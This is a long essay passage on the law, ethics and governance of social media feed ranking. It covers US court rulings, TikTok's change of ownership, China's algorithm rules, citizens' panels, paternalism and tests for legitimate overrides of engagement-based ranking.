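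The majority opinion nevertheless offered guidance, saying that a platform's selection and ordering of other people's posts by its own standards is expressive, much as a newspaper's choice of articles is. A state can't override those choices merely because it wants a better balance of views. But the majority expressly left open whether the same is true of feeds whose algorithms respond only to users' behavior, without any standards of the platform's own. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, in a separate opinion, also doubted whether an algorithm expresses anything if it simply shows people what it predicts they will like.

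A company that demotes posts because its staff consider them bad for the world is exercising the kind of judgement that the Court protected, while a company that only predicts clicks has a weaker claim to protection. The Constitution may therefore protect a correction to the objective more strongly than the engagement ranking it corrects, provided that the company makes the correction itself. If a state ordered every platform to use bridging-based ranking, it would be trying to balance the debate, which the Court said Florida and Texas could not do. Most feeds fall in between because they combine predicted engagement with filters and demotions that reflect somebody's standards.

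California has already benefited from the gap in *Moody*. In September 2025 a federal appeals court let most of SB 976 stand while the litigation continued, though it blocked a rule about hiding the number of likes. NetChoice had challenged the law on behalf of its members in general, but the court reasoned that whether a personalised feed is expressive depends on how that feed works. Individual companies can therefore still challenge the law with evidence about their own feeds.

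Treating a platform's ranking as its own speech can help the platform challenge state regulation, but it can also expose the platform to lawsuits. Section 230, a federal law from 1996, generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024) concerned a ten-year-old girl who died after imitating a dangerous "challenge" that TikTok had recommended to her. Another appeals court concluded from *Moody* that the recommendation was TikTok's own speech, so Section 230 did not protect the company. Other courts have treated recommendations as part of publishing other people's posts.

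### Trials over addictive design

Many families, schools and states have tried to avoid that argument by suing over the product's design rather than any particular post. These suits have had mixed success in challenging ranking itself. In 2023 the federal judge overseeing a large group of them held that Section 230 barred claims about using algorithms to promote addictive engagement, but let others proceed, such as claims about inadequate parental controls.

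In March 2026 a California jury found against Meta and YouTube for designing platforms that are dangerous for young people, Information Age reports. Meta later agreed to pay US$18 billion to settle claims by several states that it had targeted young users with features designed to keep them engaged, even where the content was harmful. That is a large sum even for Meta, and could change which risks its product teams are willing to take. But neither outcome establishes that ranking by engagement is unlawful, because the verdict decided one case about a combination of features and the settlement left the legal question unanswered.

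### A new owner for TikTok's algorithm

In the United States, a law changed who controls TikTok's feedback loop. Passed in April 2024, it required ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, to give up control of the American service or see it banned. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025, mainly because of the data TikTok collects about Americans. The Court did not rely on the government's other argument, that China could secretly manipulate the feed.

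A new joint venture took over TikTok's American service in January 2026. Oracle and two investment firms, Silver Lake and the Emirati company MGX, each hold 15%, and ByteDance keeps just under 20%. The venture said it would retrain, test and update the recommendation algorithm on American users' data, which Oracle would store and secure.

Retraining on American records may change the predictions for American viewers, but the venture can keep the old weights on those predictions. The records also come from ByteDance's system, so a model trained on them inherits that system's exposure bias until new exploration fills the gaps in the data. The 2024 law did not specify what the new owners should rank for, but it forbade them to cooperate with ByteDance in operating the algorithm. Some members of Congress had questioned whether a version licensed from ByteDance could meet that condition.

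The handover also showed how little outsiders can tell about such a change, because a technical fault, a newly trained model and a deliberate demotion can all look the same to someone whose video has stopped getting views. Within days of the handover, some users complained that the new owners were suppressing videos critical of President Trump, and California's governor called for an investigation. TikTok blamed a power failure at a data centre.

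### China's instructions about what to promote

China regulates the objective most directly. Its rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, ban providers from using algorithms that induce addiction or excessive spending. Other provisions resemble European rules. Users must be able to switch off recommendations based on their personal characteristics and delete the labels a system uses to describe them. Providers with the power to influence public opinion must also register their algorithms with the authorities.

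But China's rules also tell companies to uphold "mainstream" values and to display approved material prominently on front pages, in trending lists and in other conspicuous places. Between November 2024 and February 2025, the country's internet regulator ran a campaign against several problems with algorithms, including feeds that trap people in a narrow range of content. An engineer could address narrow feeds with an ordinary diversity rule in the re-ranking stage. To follow the instruction about mainstream values, someone has to decide which posts qualify, and the state has the final word.

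## Who should decide what a feed is for?

In China the state ultimately decides what a feed promotes, while in most other countries the company decides, within legal limits. Either may choose badly, but even choosing well does not settle whether they have the right to choose for everyone else. In *Communicative Justice and the Distribution of Attention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023), the philosopher Seth Lazar imagines an AI system that runs all public communication fairly and well. People could still object that nobody had authorised it to rule them.

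Lazar argues that platforms already govern, because they make and enforce the rules for how people reach one another. He judges such power by its aim, who holds it and how they use it. A decision to override engagement can therefore have a good aim and still be illegitimate if the wrong people made it or nobody could challenge it.

### Companies and users

The company's best argument for deciding is that it knows the system. It can test a change on millions of people within days and adjust a weight when creators learn to exploit it. A parliament that fixed the weight of a reply by law would need a new vote for each adjustment. Companies also claim an editor's freedom to decide what kind of publication to run, and American courts have partly accepted this claim.

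Knowing how to reach a goal doesn't give anyone the right to choose it. Hutchinson's *Instagram Chief warns against eliminating algorithms* (2026) reports a prediction by Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, that the app would be less engaging without its algorithm. Mosseri is well placed to predict this, but the dispute is over whether a feed should be as engaging as possible. Lazar accepts that competence can give companies some authority while nobody better is available, but not that ranking is merely a company's self-expression, because ranking helps determine how much power users have over one another.

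The case for letting users decide starts with autonomy. Persuasion's *Attention Is Power* defends a "freedom of attention", which it treats as part of the freedom of assembly or association, and argues that the software directing a person's attention should serve that person. Users also want different things, so no single rule can suit them all. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues cite research in which some people wanted to avoid unreliable posts, while others wanted to see the ones their relatives were reading so they could discuss them together.

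In practice the company decides which choices users get. Instagram extended its topic controls to the main feed in June 2026, but Bell (2026) noted in *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now* that the controls did not let people ask for more posts from accounts they follow.

### Elected governments

Governments can act for people whom a feed harms without their consent, and voters can remove a government more easily than users can remove the head of a company. In Scimex's *Proposed 'My feed, my way' laws*, Jacqueline Boaks, an ethicist at Curtin University, argues that nobody can have a duty to do what they cannot do, so the duty to make a feed safe must fall on the companies that can rebuild it. Her argument supports regulation, but it doesn't show that officials should choose what a feed promotes.

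Governments can also win concessions that users can't. In December 2026 Instagram let American teenagers, but not adults, opt out of its algorithm because a settlement with state attorneys general required it, according to Bell's *US teens, and only teens, can now opt out* (2026).

Lazar regards democratic authorisation as the best source of authority but worries about handing feeds to the state. Authoritarian governments would demand the same powers. A platform's users also live under many governments, so one country's rules can apply to people who never voted for them. Above all, citizens need somewhere to organise against the state, and a state that controls their feeds can make this harder. He therefore wants elected governments to set a broad mandate and stay well away from daily ranking decisions.

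### Public panels

Aviv Ovadya proposed in *Towards Platform Democracy* (Belfer Center, 2021) that platforms put their most divisive questions, including what recommenders should reward, to citizens' assemblies of ordinary people chosen by lottery. Ireland used such an assembly to help resolve its deadlock over abortion. Platforms have tried referendums, but hardly anyone voted.

Ovadya's worked example concerns political advertising on Facebook in the United States. Facebook gives a fixed sum to an independent organisation, which invites users, and perhaps affected non-users, to volunteer. A lottery then selects about 100 volunteers to match the population. They spend one to three weekends learning from experts, campaigners and company staff, and at least one more debating and voting. Facebook promises in advance to carry out any recommendation that wins more than 70% of the vote, or to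 explain in detail why it is rejecting one that wins more than 50%. The process could take less than three months.

The 70% threshold guards against an unlucky draw. Suppose 45% of the population favours a new ranking rule and the debate changes nobody's mind. A random assembly of 100 would still produce a majority for the rule about 13% of the time, but would almost never give it more than 70%. The drawback is that a rule with 65% support doesn't bind the company, so the existing ranking stays.

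There is reasonable evidence that such panels work. *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026), which proposes letting them decide how personal data is used, cites research showing that they deliberate well, can overcome polarisation and are hard for elites to manipulate. However, the lottery can select only people who accept the invitation. Even if they match the population in age or region, they may differ from it in free time or interest in the subject.

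Panels could also influence ranking more directly. *Civic Ground Truth in News Recommenders* (2025) proposes that a representative sample of the public score news stories for their civic value, and that recommenders use the scores. This goes further than offering people an on/off switch, but it has the usual problems of surveys.

Meta has run its own panels, called Community Forums, since 2022. More than 6,300 people from 32 countries took part in one on bullying in virtual reality, according to *Results of First Global Deliberative Poll® Announced by Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab*. In WIRED's *Meta Ran a Giant Experiment in Governance* (2023), Ovadya reported that 82% of participants would recommend the format for future company decisions. He called the process a valuable proof of concept, but said it would need to be more transparent and give participants more power before it could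 count as democratic.

Meta chooses the forums' subjects and says that the results "inform" its decisions. It credits the virtual-reality forum with a role in one new feature, automatic speech detection in public virtual worlds. None of the forums it lists, the latest of which discussed AI agents in November 2025, was about what its feeds should maximise. The closest was a pilot on climate misinformation with 257 people. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum* says that Meta will disclose more about how it acts on results. That would help, but there is still the risk Lazar calls "participation theater", because a company that sets the agenda and decides what to do with the answers has not given up any power.

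### Is it paternalistic to override engagement?

Many overrides that show people less of what they click on are not paternalistic, though they can seem to treat people like children. Philosophers usually call an act paternalistic if it interferes with someone's choices, without their agreement, for their own good. A platform that demotes threats against a politician does so to protect the politician, not the reader. The relevant principle is John Stuart Mill's, that society may restrict a person's liberty to prevent harm to others.

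The charge is more serious when an override is supposed to help the user, as when a platform demotes junk videos. But a platform that ranks by engagement also decides for its users what to show them. Bernstein, Christin and colleagues, in *Embedding Societal Values into Social Media Algorithms* (2023), argue that such feeds already favour the values of personal agency, enjoyment and stimulation.

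Jahanbakhsh and colleagues later found support for this in people's feeds on X. They added up how strongly the posts expressed each of 19 basic values, counting posts near the top more heavily, so the third post counted half as much as the first. Pleasure scored 8.9 and novelty 7.1, while values with a social focus averaged 1.6. When participants chose how much weight to give each value, values concerned with the welfare of others rose by 4.5 points on average, and those concerned with personal success and status by 1.3. These results don't show whether participants would open such a feed every day.

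People can also want to be protected from their own impulses. In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished first-order desires, such as wanting another cigarette, from second-order desires, such as wanting not to want one. In Allcott and colleagues' experiment, the phone users who set daily limits on their own apps were acting on a second-order desire. A feed that enforced such a limit would be carrying out the user's decision.

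This defence covers only people who endorse the limit. If 60% of users say they want fewer junk videos, the company has learned nothing about what is good for the other 40%. A default that anyone can switch off treats both groups better than a fixed rule, if the switch is easy to find and the company keeps the setting each user chose.

### What one user's consent can't cover

Even if people could choose their own feeds, which is the obvious answer to worries about paternalism, somebody would still have to decide what the default feed is for, because many people would stay with it. In the collection by Scimex, Lisa Harrison of Flinders University cites a 2025 survey of 6,217 people in six countries. Only one in five said they would switch off personalised recommendations, and a further quarter did not know.

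Consent also fails when the harm falls on someone else. Lazar imagines a man in a tank and 1,000 people who each have a button. Pressing it earns a small reward and carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of flooding the tank. If they all press, the chance that he drowns is:

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%

Nearly every button press does nothing, and no single person has taken much of a risk. In a second version, each button adds one litre of water, and the man drowns once the tank holds more than 700 litres. Here each person contributes a little to a harm that takes hundreds of people to cause. In both versions the platform corresponds to the tank, because it turns many small acts into a serious harm.

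On a real feed, a furious post about a local official might reach a million people who are all happy to see it. If one reader in 200,000 sends a threat, the official can expect five threats. She may not have an account, in which case choosing a different feed could not have protected her. In such cases, Lazar favours showing the post to fewer people rather than punishing its author, who may have done little wrong.

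Lazar gives two further reasons why consent is not enough. Someone who rejects a dominant platform's rules can only leave, and then loses the audience that everyone else still shares. And a society may want to decide together how its public debate works, which people can't do by each choosing their own feed. Ovadya also argues in the Belfer Center paper that individual controls could make collective problems worse, because the people most at risk of extremism often seek out communities that encourage it.

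This argument needs limits. Almost any political speech affects people who didn't choose to hear it, so a company or government that could act on every such effect could control nearly all of it. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest a compromise in which users set their own weights within a range based on the whole population. For example, nobody could reduce opposing values below the level in the feeds of the lowest 10% of users. This would prevent extreme settings, but the range would depend on what most people already prefer, so it would do little to help the official if most users enjoyed hostile posts.

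### Can a feed be neutral?

A company could try to avoid these disputes by ranking posts by time. This removes judgements about content from the ranking, but it favours the accounts that post most, so businesses and publishers can crowd out a user's friends. A cap of one post per account each day would reduce that advantage. Neither rule uses the content of posts or people's responses to them, but the two produce very different feeds, so someone still has to choose between them.

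Lazar makes a related point about the complaint that platforms "amplify" certain posts. To amplify a post is to give it more reach than it would otherwise have had, but there is no obvious baseline. It could be the reach of an average post, or the reach the post would have had in a chronological feed or on a private website.

The advantage of time order is that anyone can check it. A user who sees a three-hour-old post above a newer one knows the company has departed from the rule. This makes secret favouritism harder, which may be a better reason to offer a chronological feed than its supposed neutrality.

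### The power to correct is also a power to abuse

Staff who can demote posts for the public good can also change rankings to benefit the platform's owner. Lazar notes that in 2023 Elon Musk, then chief executive of Twitter, complained that he was getting too little attention there, and his posts then seem to have gone to the top of users' feeds. Employees told reporters that engineers had multiplied the scores of Musk's posts by 1,000 after President Biden's post about the Super Bowl drew more views than his.

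This favoured a person rather than a party, but the two are hard to separate. Musk was a campaign surrogate in the 2024 presidential election (Foundation for American Innovation, *How to Reclaim Social Media from Big Tech*, 2025), so any boost he still had by then would also have helped his candidate. Gauthier and colleagues found that X's algorithm favoured conservative posts in summer 2023. That doesn't establish deliberate bias, because a system that only predicts engagement could produce the same pattern if conservative posts drew more responses.

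Politicians can also pressure an owner. Platformer's *Meta surrenders to the right on speech* describes hostility to Mark Zuckerberg from both American parties, and threats that became personal in summer 2024. In a book published shortly before that year's election, Donald Trump wrote that Zuckerberg would spend the rest of his life in prison if he did anything illegal during the election. Meta loosened its speech rules in January 2025. Outsiders can't tell how much the threats contributed, but it is easier for politicians to target a decision that one person controls.

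Avoiding overrides wouldn't remove this power, because whoever sets the engagement weights can already favour one side. If one party's supporters reply more than the other's, raising the weight of a reply helps that party, and the change looks technical. But new methods make abuse easier. Bernstein and colleagues describe how to turn a social-science scale into instructions for a language model, which then labels posts for qualities such as support for partisan violence. An owner could use the same labels to promote those posts. In an experiment on X, Piccardi and colleagues used one set of criteria both to demote hostile posts and to add them to feeds. *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions* (2023), by Chenyan Jia and colleagues, acknowledges that bad actors could exploit the method and that it doesn't settle who should choose the values.

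### Tests for a legitimate override

The danger of abuse is a reason to constrain overrides. According to Lazar, rulers owe people public rules before a decision, consistent application of those rules during it, and a way to audit and contest the result afterwards. These duties suggest four tests for a change in ranking.

Publishing a specific aim, such as "reducing the number of threats that candidates receive, without reducing the reach of criticism", would let outsiders judge whether a change to the feed had failed. "Making the feed healthier" is too vague for anyone to judge. Bernstein and colleagues worry that openness about values could help people game the system, but a company can publish its aim without publishing every detail of its classifier.

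To measure the effects of a new ranking, the company should keep a random group of users on the old one and publish the comparison. Bernstein and colleagues recommend that it also report which posts rose and fell, and which creators gained and lost. If the new ranking is meant to protect people outside the platform, the company also needs to measure what happens to them, because clicks don't capture that.

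Individual appeals suit bans better than ranking. Suppose a classifier wrongly demotes 2% of one party's ordinary posts and 6% of another's. No single author could detect the difference, but an auditor with access to the data could. Lazar therefore thinks that challenges to ranking should concern its effects on the whole system, and that someone should be able to bring them on behalf of the community.

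An override should cover only what its aim requires, and it should expire unless someone reviews the results and renews it. Otherwise a rule introduced for an election could stay in force for years after the danger has passed.

Few engagement rankings would pass these tests either, so the tests don't favor engagement. Companies seldom publish their ranking weights or report who loses from them, and the weights have no expiry date.

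### The demotion of political content

Facebook's demotion of political posts from 2021 to 2025 passed some of these tests and failed others. The company announced the policy and gave its reason. It measured the effects, but the public learned about the losses to reputable publishers from a newspaper. A publisher that thought this unfair could not appeal to an independent body with the power to change the ranking. If users mainly wanted fewer inflammatory posts, the policy was also broader than its aim required. The reversal in 2025 had no better authority behind it, since Meta again decided alone and did so under political pressure.

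The four claimants would judge the demotion differently. A company may simply want a cheerful product. Bernstein and colleagues note that TikTok aims to be "the last happy corner of the internet" and that Meta's Threads said it did not aim to amplify politics. A music magazine can ignore elections without wronging anyone, but far more people depend on a large platform for news than on a music magazine. Lazar also argues that people who have built an audience in good faith have a legitimate interest in keeping it.

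Defenders of user choice would give each person a switch to set how much politics they see. That would satisfy most individual complaints but could still weaken public debate. Suppose a plan to close a hospital affects 100,000 people, and a petition needs 2,000 signatures to stop it. If 40% of them see the petition and one in 20 of those signs, it gets exactly the 2,000 it needs. If half of the 100,000 then choose less politics, and this cuts their chance of seeing the petition from 40% to 10%, the number who see it falls from 40,000 to 25,000 and it gets only 1,250 signatures. Everyone loses the hospital, including those who kept politics switched on, even though each person made a reasonable choice about their own feed.

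Lazar thinks shared attention matters because people can't hold the powerful to account unless they can find others with the same concern. Bernstein and colleagues draw on the philosopher Nancy Fraser to add that marginalised groups often need spaces of their own before they can be heard elsewhere. Engagement ranking can help members of these groups find one another, but it can also help people who want to harass them.

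Elected governments have a legitimate interest in reducing threats and incitement, but they are poor judges of how much politics citizens should see. A party in office can usually get attention through its announcements and the press, while an unknown challenger may depend on recommendations. A government that favoured showing less politics in feeds would therefore tend to protect itself, even if it treated every party's posts alike.

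A public panel has less to gain from either answer. Its members could hear from publishers, campaigners and users tired of arguments, and they might prefer to demote hostile posts while leaving other political posts alone. They would still have to decide what counts as hostile, and some people would reject their answer. Their decision would carry more weight than a survey only if Meta let them choose the question and committed in advance to following the result.
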